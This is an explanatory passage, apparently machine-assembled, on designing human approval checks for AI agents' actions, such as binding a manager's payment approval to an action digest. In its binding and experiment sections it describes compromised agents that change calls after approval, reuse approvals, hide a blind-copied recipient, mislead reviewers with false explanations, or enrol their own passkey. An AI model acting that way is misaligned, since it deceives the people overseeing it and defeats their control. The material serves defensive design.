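Running totals create extra work, because a supplier that sends honest invoices every week will soon exceed Ana's limit, and Ben will then have to approve small routine payments. The company can avoid this by giving regular suppliers a higher total, but it should decide that in advance and record the decision.

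### Delegation, escalation and emergencies

Suppose Ben goes on leave for two weeks and Ana covers for him. Giving her his phone and PIN is the worst way to arrange this, because the records would show Ben approving payments that Ana approved. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's model of role-based access control doesn't let him pass his authority to her at his own discretion either, just as a doctor who may prescribe drugs can't pass that right to a nurse.

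The company can instead record a delegation in its directory. The entry should name Ana, the type of payment, her temporary limit, and the delegation's start and end dates. She answers with her own passkey, and the log shows that she acted under Ben's delegation. Her temporary limit can't exceed his, and it may be sensible to make it lower. If her limit is 25,000 euros, the payment of 48,000 goes to Chloe.

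If Ben delegates his authority to Ana, the delegation should end early if he loses his role, and she shouldn't be able to delegate it further. She also shouldn't use it to approve a payment that Ben requested before he left. Simply comparing the requester's name with the approver's would find no conflict, but she would be using his authority to approve his own request.

Escalation sends a request to a different reviewer because the first one can't decide it or hasn't answered. The new reviewer should pass the role sufficiency rule, and isn't necessarily the first reviewer's boss. The validator has to run the whole test again, whoever answers. Bhadane and colleagues also distinguish actions that nobody in the organisation may take. Escalating one of these wastes a more senior person's time, because that person can't approve it either.

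The system should treat a rejection differently from silence. In Schrock's design, a reviewer who refuses a request signs the refusal, and that request can never be approved afterwards. If Ben rejects the supplier payment, the system shouldn't automatically ask Chloe for a second opinion. Anyone with good reason to try again should start a new request that shows Chloe what Ben decided.

Sometimes no suitable reviewer answers. AWS recommends setting a time limit, after which the system notifies other reviewers, escalates to management, or falls back to a safe option, typically blocking the action. The system should never treat the end of the time limit as approval. Schrock (2026) explains in *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* that a missing approval is missing evidence, which a system that requires human authorisation must treat as insufficient. If silence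 counted as approval, payments would be most likely to run without review when everyone was busy or away.

Refusing an action can cause problems, for example if a late payment stops a delivery. For a few actions, such as shutting down an overheating machine, waiting may be more dangerous than acting. The company should write a rule in advance that allows these actions without approval, which is better than letting them go ahead because a timer ran out.

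Many organisations provide emergency access, often called break-glass access, for urgent, unforeseen cases. Bhadane and colleagues mention it only briefly, as privileged access that the system logs. Sound emergency access is limited to named people, expires within hours, alerts someone else immediately, and requires a recorded reason and a later review. The agent must have no way to invoke it. The company should also track how often people use it, because weekly use is a sign that the ordinary limits or cover arrangements are wrong.

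### Authority that changes before execution

Ben approves the 48,000 euro supplier payment at ten in the morning. At noon the company moves him to another department, and at four the payment run starts. His approval was valid when he gave it, but by four he no longer has any authority over supplier payments.

Bhadane and colleagues study this gap between approval and execution. In their main example, an insurance agent is allowed to approve claims below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. Their controller records every fact the approval relied on, including the limits and the person's authority, and withdraws permission if any of them changes. It checks again immediately before execution, in a step that no relevant change can interrupt.

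The approval stays withdrawn even if the original facts become true again. If the company reversed Ben's transfer at three o'clock, his morning approval would still not count, and he would have to approve the payment again. This way, nobody has to work out later whether his authority had lapsed when it was needed.

The paper tests the design on 42 scripted cases. In 15 of them, a later change made the approval invalid. The controller stopped 14 of these actions before they ran and arranged compensation for the other, whose approval became invalid after the action was sent. A simpler system that never rechecked approvals stopped none. This comparison provides little evidence about real products, because the authors wrote the cases themselves and chose a comparison system that could not recheck anything. They acknowledge that an ordinary policy check at execution could catch many of the same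 changes.

The controller sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a human, while the simpler system sent 5. It also held one harmless action because the amount had changed, though the new amount was still within the same person's limit. An extra request to Ben is reasonable for a bank transfer that the company may never recover. For actions that are easy to undo, the company could check only whether the reviewer still has the role.

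### Who really made the request

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever requests an action may not also approve it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the example that no single person should be able to both initiate a payment and authorise it. They describe a static rule, which bars anyone who can initiate payments from authorising them, and a dynamic rule, which lets the same person do both jobs but never for the same payment. Enforcing the static rule requires only a list of roles, while enforcing the dynamic rule also requires the user's identity.

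A company with three approvers will probably need the dynamic rule, since the static one would stop Chloe from ever requesting anything. However, in the standard that Ferraiolo and colleagues proposed in 2001, a "dynamic" rule only limits which roles a person can have active at the same time. For example, a cashier who is also a cashier supervisor must drop the first role before taking up the second. That rule alone would not stop Chloe from requesting a payment in one role and then switching roles to approve it, so the validator has to compare the people involved in each payment.

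Agents make it harder to check that the requester and the approver are different people. If Chloe tells the purchasing agent to pay the supplier, the software may record the agent as the requester. The check will then always pass, because no human reviewer is the agent. Chloe could approve her own payment, and the log would show two parties.

The company therefore has to record who the agent is acting for and treat that person as the requester. Trusted software should take the person's name from the session in which the instruction arrived, not from the agent's account of it. If several people gave instructions that led to the payment, none of them should approve it.

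The requester's identity is less clear when an agent starts work by itself, for example because an invoice has arrived. The company could reasonably treat the person who set up the automatic task as a requester, together with anyone who entered or changed the supplier's details. If it can't identify anyone, it should at least bar the agent's owner from approving, since the owner can change how the agent behaves.

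### GitHub's review rules

GitHub, which hosts software projects, applies many of these rules. Developers propose changes through pull requests, and a project can require a minimum number of approvals before anyone merges a change into the main code. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, developers cannot approve their own pull requests.

The same page extends this to GitHub's coding agent, Copilot. A developer who assigns Copilot to an issue can't approve the resulting pull request. In its guide to reviewing Copilot's work, GitHub instead says that the developer can approve it, but the approval doesn't count towards the required number. Either way, somebody else must approve, so GitHub treats the person who gave the agent its task as a requester.

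GitHub also has a version of the domain condition. A project can keep a file that names code owners, the people responsible for particular parts of the code. According to Graphite's guide to these settings, GitHub automatically asks the owners to review changes to their code, and a project can make their review compulsory. When it does, a senior developer's approval of a change to the payment code can't replace the code owner's.

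Projects can also turn on a setting for stale reviews, which cancels earlier approvals when the code changes, so reviewers have to look again. This protects against a change in the work but not in the reviewer's authority, so it covers only part of the gap that Bhadane and colleagues describe.

Auditors should know about two exceptions. Repository owners and administrators can merge a pull request that nobody has approved, which is similar to emergency access but without an expiry time. Also, since 1 September 2026, a project can choose to count Copilot's reviews as required approvals, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and is off by default. If a project requires only one approval and turns the feature on, a change can be merged without a second person having read it. A company that relies on "one required approval"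 as evidence of human review should check this setting.

### More than one reviewer

For the most consequential actions, a company may want a quorum, a set number of distinct authorised reviewers who must all approve. For instance, it could require two for any payment above 100,000 euros. Reviewers can't add their limits together. Ana and Ben can't jointly authorise a payment of 55,000 euros because their limits total 60,000, since neither has authority over a payment of that size. The policy should state which roles must take part and whether each reviewer has to pass the full role sufficiency rule.

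In Schrock's quorum design, every reviewer signs separately for the same action, and the validator confirms that each one is on the list of reviewers for that action. The reviewers must be different people, and none of them can be the requester. They must also use different keys, because one phone enrolled under two names would otherwise count as two people. By default, all approvals must be timestamped within 15 minutes of the first. If any check fails, the whole quorum fails, and an incomplete quorum authorises nothing.

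With a quorum, one stolen phone or one dishonest reviewer is no longer enough to approve an action. Schrock says it doesn't stop reviewers from colluding, or one person from enrolling under two identities. A quorum also helps with honest mistakes, but often less than people expect.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of the bad requests they see. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss 20% of 20%, which is 4%. Out of 1,000 bad requests, 40 get through, compared with 200 for a single reviewer.

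Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared cause, such as a false entry in the supplier database that both of them trust. Both reviewers miss those 100 requests. Each also misses 100 of the remaining 900, or one in nine, for other reasons. If these other mistakes are independent, about 11 of the 900 get past both reviewers. In total, 111 bad requests get through, or about 11%. That is still a large improvement on one reviewer, but nearly three times the 4% that would get through if all their mistakes were independent.

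A third reviewer of the same kind would hardly help. If the reviewers' mistakes were fully independent, only 8 of the 1,000 bad requests would get past all three. With the shared cause, about 101 would, because a third person who trusts the same database misses the same 100 requests. Having one reviewer check something different would help more, such as phoning the supplier on a known number to confirm the bank account. Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend giving separate tasks to people with different skills or interests to make collusion less likely, but this also reduces shared mistakes.

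Reviewers may also become less careful when they know that someone else is checking. Schrock warns that a quorum can spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels their decision matters. If two reviewers relax until each misses 45% of bad requests, together they miss about 20% even if their mistakes are independent, which is as many as one careful reviewer would miss. The draft therefore reserves quorums for rare, high-consequence actions and recommends monitoring how quickly people sign and how often they refuse.

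For high-value actions with a fixed order of reviewers, Schrock's draft suggests showing each reviewer what the earlier ones decided, partly to prevent a dishonest system from telling them different things. But if Chloe sees that Ben has approved, she may look less closely, which would make their mistakes less independent. A company could show her Ben's decision only after she has recorded her own.

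### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act contains a quorum rule, but it applies only to remote biometric identification systems. These identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a street camera with a database. Nobody using such a system may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

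The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the most likely uses of the technology, so this exception could matter a great deal.

The article doesn't apply to the supplier payment. It also doesn't apply to a face check that only confirms Ben's identity, because the Act excludes such checks from its definition of these systems. A company that requires two approvals for large payments is following its own policy or another law.

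Article 14(5) does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Mohsenzadegan and colleagues cite Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 as having changed parts of the AI Act's timetable. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, so Article 14(5) will apply from then.

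## Checking that the approval covers this exact action

The validator has confirmed that the response came from Ben's enrolled phone and that Ben may release 48,000 euros to this supplier. It hasn't yet confirmed that the payment about to run is the one he saw. In the minutes or hours that can pass between his tap and the transfer, the purchasing agent might retry with a different account number or request the same payment twice. Binding ties his approval to one exact action, so it can't authorise any other.

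The procedure has seven steps.

1. The gateway rewrites the agent's tool call in a standard form that contains every detail of the action, and stores it.
2. It computes the action digest, a short fingerprint of that standard form.
3. It builds a trusted card from the same standard form and shows the card to Ben.
4. Ben approves, and his passkey signs a challenge that contains the digest.
5. When the payment is due, the validator compares the digest of the action about to run with the digest Ben signed.
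6. The validator marks the approval as used.
7. The executor runs the stored action and ignores any later copy from the agent.

### From payment to digest

The same payment can reach the gateway in many forms. The agent might put the amount before or after the account number, and might write the account number with or without spaces. A digest depends on the exact bytes, so each version would produce a different digest. The gateway therefore has to convert the payment to a single form before computing the digest.

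For structured data in JSON, a common text format, the internet standard RFC 8785 defines such a form. It sorts the field names, removes optional spaces, and allows only one way of writing each number and string. The supplier payment could look like this:

```
{"action":"bank_transfer","amount_cents":4800000,"currency":"EUR","from_account":"operating","invoice":"2026-1187","to_account":"DE00123456780000000001","to_name":"Supplier GmbH"}
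```

The digest is then

h = SHA-256(canonical JSON of the action)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function that turns an input of any length into a 256-bit digest. If the payment amount changes by one cent, roughly half of the digest's bits change. Two different payments could in principle share a digest, but the best known general method of finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer can make. The digest can therefore stand in for the whole payment.

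RFC 8785 standardises the format but not the meaning, so two spellings of the same account number produce different hashes unless the gateway first converts them to a standard form. *Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a control layer for agents, aims to make equivalent actions identical whatever framework or protocol they came through. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, ASU (Agent Step-Up), does this with separate rules for each type of value, such as writing file paths out in full and converting email addresses to lower case. It also has a fixed list of fields for each tool and refuses calls that contain any others. A call may contain only one amount, so a second figure can't cancel out the first.

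If the gateway normalizes actions too little before hashing them, harmless differences will block valid payments, which is annoying but safe. Normalizing too much can give two different actions the same digest. Executing the stored, normalized action limits the damage, because a detail dropped before hashing can't reach the bank.

Numbers need particular care. Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's approval software wrote decimal numbers in Python's style instead of the style RFC 8785 requires. Three of their five sample numbers would have produced a different digest in a checker written in another language. This mismatch blocks actions rather than letting wrong ones through, and storing money as a whole number of cents avoids it.

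The digest should also cover the final values, not references to them. Suppose it covers "supplier 1187" and the executor looks up that supplier's bank account at the moment of payment. Anyone who can edit the supplier database can then redirect the 48,000 euros without changing the digest. If the digest covers the account number itself, the same edit has no effect on a payment Ben has already approved.

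### Building the trusted card

Ben can't read a digest, so he has to rely on the card. The amount on his screen is the amount the executor will pay, because the gateway builds the card from the stored action. The agent's explanation is not part of the action or its digest. If the card includes the explanation, it belongs in a separate box with a warning that the agent wrote it and it may be false.

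Even a card built this way needs safeguards, because the agent chose many of the values on it. Kodathala and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent sends the email but blind-copies another address and omits this from its description. A card that showed only the "to" field would also omit the blind copy. ASU's card lists every recipient in its title and flags addresses the user has never sent to before.

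Its other rules deal with values that a reviewer could misread. The card replaces invisible characters with visible markers and shortens very long values, adding a warning and a button to expand them. It puts quotation marks around text, so that the word "true" doesn't look like a yes/no setting. Field names that the agent chose appear in their own section, so the reviewer can't mistake them for the gateway's labels. The rules are meant to prevent two different actions from producing the same card.

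A system can bind an action well but display it poorly. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a specification for purchases by agents, the signed limits identify a merchant by a unique identifier. According to Kodathala and colleagues, AP2's sample card shows a name the merchant picks, so two merchants can look the same to the user. Ben's card should therefore show the supplier's name and full account number, and say whether the company has paid that account before.

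### Signing the digest and checking it

In an ordinary passkey login, the challenge is a random value. ASU computes it from the approval instead:

c = SHA-256(canonical JSON of {purpose, h, request identifier, nonce, grant digest})

The purpose is a fixed label that stops a signature made for something else, such as a login, from counting as an approval. The request identifier ties the signature to one approval request, and the nonce is a value the gateway has never used before. The grant digest is empty unless Ben is also allowing similar payments in future. His passkey signs c, and since c depends on h, the signature covers every detail of the payment.

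ASU puts these values in labelled fields because joining them without labels would be ambiguous. Request 12 with nonce 345 and request 123 with nonce 45 would both give 12345, so a signature for one could pass as a signature for the other.

Only Ben's signature over the digest counts as an approval. The digest alone does not prove consent, because the agent can compute it as easily as the gateway can.

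If the executor is a separate program from the gateway, ASU can give it a short-lived signed token that contains the digest, the name of the system meant to receive it, an expiry time and a single-use number. The executor then makes the comparison itself before contacting the bank.

The comparison has to happen on every route to execution. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), another design record from the content management system with the faulty approver check, describes a digest meant to catch a review that had gone out of date. The check was only in the code behind one screen, and a second interface for approving the same runs never returned a digest, so there was nothing to compare. A company can avoid this by putting the check in the executor, which every route must use.

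### Expiry and single use

If the agent resubmits the supplier payment unchanged the next day, its digest will still match Ben's approval, and a validator that only compares digests will allow a second payment. An approval therefore also needs limits on when, where and how often it can be used.

In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), the reviewer uses a key to sign the action's hash together with a nonce, a validity window and an audience, which is the system allowed to rely on the approval. The audience matters if the company also has a test system. Ben might approve a 48,000-euro payment there to see how the screen works, and that approval must not release real money.

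In teaching slides from UT Austin, an approval expires after 15 minutes and the executor can use the approval's nonce only once. A short window suits an action that runs as soon as the reviewer agrees. But if a company sends its payments to the bank at four in the afternoon and Ben approves one at ten in the morning, his approval will expire hours before the payment runs. The company could ask him shortly before the payment run, or it could let approvals last until the end of the day and recheck more details before paying. It should set a separate limit on how long Ben has to answer, because a request can wait overnight without much risk as long as the payment runs soon after he approves it.

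Some facts can change without altering the payment's details. The slides' example appears to involve sending a student some course material. Just before running the action, the system checks that the file is the one the reviewer saw, that nobody has attempted the quiz, and that the quiz is still unpublished. If any of this has changed, the system must stop and prepare a new request. For the supplier payment, the gateway would recheck Ben's authority and check that invoice 2026-1187 is still unpaid.

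To ensure that each approval is used only once, the validator should check it and mark it as used in one indivisible step, as with the running totals, before anything goes to the bank.

If the connection fails just after the validator marks the approval, nobody knows whether the bank received the payment. Retrying could pay the supplier twice, and not retrying could leave it unpaid. The usual solution is to send the bank a fixed reference for each approval, so that it treats a second message with the same reference as a repeat. If the bank doesn't support this, a person should check the account before anyone retries.

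The record of used approvals must also be stored where the agent can't reset it. If it is part of the agent's saved state, restoring a copy from before an approval was used makes that approval look unused.

### Which changes invalidate Ben's approval

The table applies these rules to changes that might follow Ben's approval of the 48,000 euros.

| What happens after Ben approves | Does the digest still match? | Can the payment go ahead? |
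|---|---|---|
| The amount rises to 48,001 euros | No | No |
| The amount falls to 40,000 euros | No | No |
| The supplier's account number changes | No | No |
| The currency changes to dollars | No | No |
| The agent sends the same fields in a different order | Yes | Yes |
| The agent rewrites its explanation | Yes | Yes |
| The approval expires | Yes | No |
| The agent requests the same payment after it has run | Yes | No, the approval has been used |
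| Somebody pays the invoice by another route | Yes | No, if the gateway rechecks the invoice |

The check blocks the smaller payment even though Ben has already agreed to spend more. A digest can only show that something changed, not whether the change is harmless, and underpaying a supplier can break a contract. If the company wants to allow smaller payments, it needs an explicit rule that Ben can see when he approves.

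The company also has to decide what to do with the original approval after a mismatch. The stored payment is still the one Ben agreed to, so the gateway could refuse the changed version and later run the original. For large payments, it is safer to cancel both and alert someone. An agent that sends different details after an approval is either malfunctioning or under someone else's control, and the company should find out which before it pays.

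### Dynamic linking in European payments

This problem arose in banking before it arose with AI agents. A customer could type a valid one-time code into a page that showed one payment while criminals used the code for another. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) addresses this with a requirement called dynamic linking. It ties the authentication code to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to, and the payment provider may accept the code only for that amount and payee. The second part of Kodathala and colleagues' test is based on this rule.

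The article also requires providers to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information on the payer's screen at every stage. So the law, like a trusted card, covers the display as well as the code. The European Banking Authority confirmed in a published answer that the regulation specifies no technical solution and that the payer's own device doesn't have to compute the code.

The rules apply to payment providers and not to a company's internal approvals, so Ben's employer can't assume that its bank's check covers those approvals. Copying Article 5 exactly would also leave gaps. For a batch of payments, Article 5 requires the code to be specific to the total and the payees. Read literally, this would allow someone to move 10,000 euros from one supplier in the batch to another, because neither the total nor the list of payees would change. The company's digest should cover each payment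 in the batch separately.

An agent's actions also have important details beyond the amount and payee. Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU's full card with one that showed only those two. With an agent that described its actions honestly and a simulated reviewer that sometimes missed differences, 20% of attacks succeeded against the shorter card and 6% against the full one. For instance, an email can do harm through its text or an extra recipient, neither of which appeared on the shorter card.

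### Four designs compared

Four recent designs handle binding and display differently.

| Design | What the approval is tied to | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's ADR 0030 | A digest of the whole action | Whatever the host program displays |
| MCP elicitation, form mode | No particular action | A message that the server wrote |
| CHEQ | A signed object with the operation, its values and their descriptions | A page built from that object |
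| ASU | A digest of the whole action, signed with the reviewer's passkey | A card built from that action |

In June 2026, Microsoft accepted Architecture Decision Record (ADR) 0030, which specifies how its Agent Governance Toolkit should handle approvals. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the design hashes the action in the RFC 8785 format, uses each approval only once, and blocks the action if any check fails. It also does not accept a language model's output in place of a human decision.

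They judged ADR 0030 the strongest outside design they tested. The software rejected every action that changed after approval, and an extra field hidden in the call altered the digest. But ADR 0030 doesn't require the reviewer's own signature on the action. It also leaves the screen to the program that hosts the agent, so a company that adopts it still has to build the trusted card.

**MCP elicitation.** The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A server provides the tools, and a client, usually the application the person is using, calls them. Elicitation lets a server request information from the person during a task. It has a form mode, in which the client displays the question, and a URL mode, which sends the person to a web page outside the client. Model Context Protocol (2025) doesn't prescribe a user interface, but bans servers from requesting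 passwords or payment credentials through a form.

Nothing in the protocol connects a user's answer on a form to a particular action, even though the form looks like an approval. Kodathala and colleagues ran a server whose payment tool asked for confirmation. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced the same confirmation request, and both ran after the user accepted. Messages with hundreds of invisible characters also reached the client unchanged. The researchers note that the specification already directs sensitive interactions to URL mode, so their findings apply to people who use forms for interactions that need more protection.

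A July 2026 revision changed how the server asks the person a question. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the server used to contact the client while still working on the call, but now it replies that it needs input and attaches an opaque token. The client then calls again with the person's answer and the token. A server could use the token to find the payment it had stored, but its developer has to build that link. Model Context Protocol's developer guide *input_required* also advises servers to treat the returned answers as untrusted. For Ben's payment, an "accept" from the client is not enough without evidence that Ben gave it.

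*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposes a protocol that handles confirmation outside the language model. When an agent tries to book a flight, the airline's server puts the booking on hold and returns a set of web addresses. The user's application opens one of them, which leads to a confirmation server that the user trusts. After the user logs in, this server fetches a signed object from the airline containing the flight number, date and price. The server displays these details and, if the user accepts, adds its own signature. The airline then completes the booking.

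The object also contains the descriptions that the user reads, such as "the overnight flight from EWR to MAD". Signing these preserves what the user was told as well as what the airline did, which would help in a later dispute. However, the confirmation server signs on the user's behalf, so anyone who controls that server could forge a confirmation, whereas a passkey signature requires the user's device. The web addresses also pass through the agent, so the user has to check that the page belongs to the confirmation server.

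CHEQ can also keep private details from the agent. A bank could offer a tool called "transfer funds" that takes no values, then ask the user for the accounts and the amount on its own page. But the bank then never creates the signed object, so the user loses that record. The proposal is an Internet-Draft from October 2025 with an expiry date of 22 April 2026. It requires protection against reused confirmations but leaves the signature format undecided, and its sample object has a date but no nonce or expiry.

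ASU is the only one of the four that combines a digest of the full action, a card built from that action and a signature from the reviewer's own device. Kodathala and colleagues, who don't claim to have invented these parts, built ASU as a reference for testing other designs. That makes it the best source of measurements, but their results for ASU itself aren't independent.

### What the ASU experiments found

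The researchers ran 27,108 scripted trials in which a fully compromised agent tried one technique at a time and software acted as the reviewer. They compared ASU with an otherwise similar gateway where the reviewer used a phone to approve a whole run or session.

Four of the techniques took effect after the reviewer had approved the action. The agent changed the details of the call, reused an old approval, extended a standing permission to a new recipient, or relied on a file link that pointed somewhere else by the time the action ran. All four succeeded every time against the unbound approval and never against ASU.

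These results come from only 20 trials for each technique and design. Twenty failures alone would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The small sample matters little here because the gateway stores one action and runs only that one, so changing the call afterwards has no effect. The experiment mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

Binding can't help if the reviewer is misled before approving, so the researchers also tested the card. They paired user tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark with harmful tasks that an attacker wanted done. The agent requested the harmful action while claiming to carry out the user's task. The attack succeeded in 54% of the 609 pairs when the card showed the agent's claim, and in 3% with the trusted card. All the successful attacks with the trusted card used actions that the policy allowed without asking anyone.

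The 609 pairs reuse 26 harmful tasks, so they provide less evidence than 609 pairs built from separate tasks would. Allowing for this, the researchers give 95% confidence intervals of 42% to 65% for the agent's description and 0% to 11% for the trusted card. The intervals are far apart, so the improvement is clearly real for this kind of reviewer.

However, this reviewer was a program that compared the entire card with the correct action for the task. The researchers call it an upper bound, because no person could be so thorough. They also tried a simulated reviewer that believed the agent's explanation whenever the card included it. With that reviewer, 54% of attacks succeeded whether or not the card was the trusted one. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%.

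None of these experiments involved human subjects, so they can't show how often Ben would notice a wrong account number at the end of a long day. The results show how much a careful reviewer could gain from an accurate card, and they support leaving the agent's explanation off the card for large payments. Ben would lose some context, but he could open the invoice.

### What the formal proof assumes

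Tests can only cover attacks that somebody has thought of, so Kodathala and colleagues also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, the tool that had found the enrolment attack. In the model, the agent chooses every action and explanation, sees everything the gateway returns, including every passkey signature, and can send the gateway any message. Tamarin checked all possible sequences of events over an unlimited number of sessions and proved that, under three assumptions, an action runs only if the human approved that action beforehand. The researchers then removed the assumptions one at a time.

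| Assumption | What happens without it | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer decides from the trusted part of the card | The reviewer believes a false explanation and approves a different payment | The signature covers the payment that runs |
| Only the real reviewer can enrol their first passkey | The agent enrols its own passkey and approves its own actions | Each approval still works only once |
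| The page that requests the signature shows the matching card | The reviewer sees one payment and signs another | The signature covers the payment that runs |

Single use needs none of the three assumptions, because the gateway enforces it by itself. In two of the three failures in the right-hand column, Ben's own phone produces a correct signature on the exact payment that the bank receives, even though he never agreed to it. Kodathala and colleagues therefore claim only that an outsider can verify which digest the reviewer's key signed. Proving that the reviewer saw the payment also requires trusting the page.

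The proof applies to a simplified model, not to the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of code, which could contain mistakes that the model doesn't. It assumes that nobody can find two actions with the same digest. It also leaves out expiry times, so finding errors in how the gateway handles them would require ordinary tests.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit by altering another company's web interface, which Bybit's signers used to review transactions. Bybit kept the cryptocurrency in a wallet that required signatures from several people. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

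The signatures were genuine and came from people with enough authority. They covered exactly the transaction that ran, so comparing digests would have found nothing wrong. This was still approval spoofing, because nobody had agreed to hand over the wallet. Requiring several signers gave little protection because they all relied on the same altered interface and so made the same mistake.

A passkey would not have solved this either, because the signers would still have relied on the page. Ben would have the same problem if someone altered the gateway's approval page. The company can reduce the risk by strictly limiting who may change that page and having a second person review every change. For the largest payments, it could also show the action on a second screen, using separate software that reads the details directly from the data Ben is about to sign.

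The executor could guard against altered screens by accepting only ordinary transfers to accounts the company has already verified and refusing everything else, even with a valid signature. Such a rule might have stopped the Bybit transaction, which did something quite different from the transfer on the signers' screens. With this rule in place for Ben's payment, an altered page could at worst send 48,000 euros to the wrong supplier, and the company would have a reasonable chance of getting the money back.

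## Checking changes, conditions and standing permissions

Ben has so far approved the 48,000 euro payment exactly as the agent proposed it, but reviewers often want something slightly different. He might agree to pay 40,000 now and withhold the rest until some missing goods arrive. He might write "fine if legal agrees", or tick a box to skip reviewing similar payments in future. None of these answers is a plain yes to the stored action, so the validator has more to check.

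An approval with changes creates a new action. The policy paused a payment of 48,000 euros, the role sufficiency rule compared that amount with Ben's limit, and the action digest covers the same amount. If the validator substitutes Ben's new figure and continues, the bank receives a payment that no software has checked, even though a genuine reviewer chose the amount.

### From an edit to a new action

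The validator can handle an edited response in six steps.

1. Accept changes only to listed fields. For a bank transfer, the company might let reviewers edit the amount, the supplier's account and the reference text, but not the account the money comes from. If a response changes anything else, the validator rejects the whole response. Ignoring the extra change would leave Ben believing that it took effect.

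2. Compute the difference. The gateway rewrites the edited action in the standard form and compares it with the stored one, field by field. It needs a rule for missing fields, because a response without an invoice number could mean "leave it alone" or "remove it".

3. Classify the change. Let E(a) be everything that action a does. An edit from a to b narrows the action if E(b) is a proper subset of E(a), and widens it if E(a) is a proper subset of E(b). In all other cases, b is a different action.

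4. Run the policy and the role sufficiency rule again on the edited action, including the running total for the supplier.

5. Issue a new digest and close the original request. If both versions stayed open, the company could pay 88,000 euros.

6. Ask for fresh confirmation where needed. Any signature Ben has already given covers 48,000 euros and doesn't match the new digest.

The last step takes Ben little effort if he edits before he signs. The gateway rebuilds the trusted card with his new amount, and he confirms it once with his passkey. The rebuilt card also shows him how the gateway interpreted the amount, so he can catch mistakes. For example, if Ben types "40.000", he may mean forty thousand, as it would in German notation, while the software parses it as forty.

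| Ben's edit | Type of change | What the validator does |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the amount to 40,000 euros | Narrowing | Accepts Ben's signature on the new amount |
| Raises the amount to 49,000 euros | Widening | Asks Chloe, because Ben chose the extra 1,000 himself |
| Raises the amount to 60,000 euros | Widening | Asks Chloe, because this also exceeds Ben's limit |
| Changes the supplier's account | Different action | Closes the request and starts a new one |
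| Changes the account the money comes from | Not an editable field | Rejects the response |

The 49,000 euros would be within Ben's limit, but nobody else asked for the extra 1,000. If he could add and approve it, he would be both requester and approver, which separation of duties forbids. A reviewer who widens an action should therefore count as one of its requesters. The same applies if Ben changes the supplier's account. Chloe then has to decide on the new request, and somebody should confirm the account with the supplier first.

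Cutting the payment to 40,000 euros raises no such problem, because another person had already asked for all of that money. It leaves 8,000 euros owing on the invoice, so the gateway has to track the unpaid balance and not just whether the invoice is paid. Taken alone, a later request for the 8,000 euros would be small enough for Ana to approve, but it would bring the running total to 48,000, so it would go to Ben.

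### When a smaller number does more damage

Suppose an agent that tidies a customer database proposes to delete every record that nobody has used for ten years, and the filter matches 200 records. If a reviewer changes "ten" to "two", the filter matches 30,000, so lowering the number in the request increases the damage. Deleting one of the filter's conditions can also increase the damage, because a filter with fewer conditions usually matches more records.

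The validator therefore has to compare what the two actions do rather than the numbers in them. The gateway can run each filter as a read-only search and list the records it matches. The edit narrows the deletion only if every record on the new list was also on the old one. A lower count is not enough, since the new filter might match 150 records that were never on the old list. The stored action should contain the list itself, because the filter could match more records by the time the deletion runs.

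Lowering a limit or deleting entries from a setting can also expand what an agent is allowed to do. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that spend money under rules set by a person. Lowering the minimum balance in those rules lets the agent spend more. Emptying the list of permitted payees removes the restriction on whom the agent can pay, because the software checks the list only when it has entries.

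AESP lists eight kinds of change that loosen a standing rule. Three of them, raising a budget, broadening the agent's scope and emptying the payee list, require a biometric check on the owner's phone. The other five, which include adding a payee and extending an expiry date, require ordinary confirmation. A company could write a similar table for the fields its reviewers may edit, recording which changes to each field make the action narrower. If the software can't determine whether an edit is narrower, it should treat the edit as a different action.

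### How frameworks let reviewers edit

Some systems avoid the problem by not letting reviewers edit requests. In the examples in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a reviewer can approve or reject an expense but can't change it. Ben would have to reject the request for 48,000 euros and wait for a new one for 40,000, which would go through every check. This takes longer, but it is probably the best choice for a company whose reviewers rarely need to change anything.

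LangChain's *human in the loop* guide lists four answers a reviewer can give: approve, edit, reject, and respond, which is for tools that ask the user a question. Developers choose which answers each tool accepts. In the guide's example, the reviewer can edit a file before the agent writes it but can only approve or reject database commands, a restriction that suits the problem with filters.

LangChain's newer per-call mode checks an edited call against the tool's schema, the list of fields and value types that the tool accepts. If the edit leaves out a required field, the framework rejects it and the reviewer can correct it. Tools described with a raw JSON schema don't get this check. The check can confirm that 60,000 is a valid number but not that Ben may release that amount, so the developer has to add the policy and authority checks.

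In LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware* reference, an edited answer contains the tool's name as well as its values. An edit could therefore name a different tool, and a validator should treat that as a different action, no matter how similar the values are.

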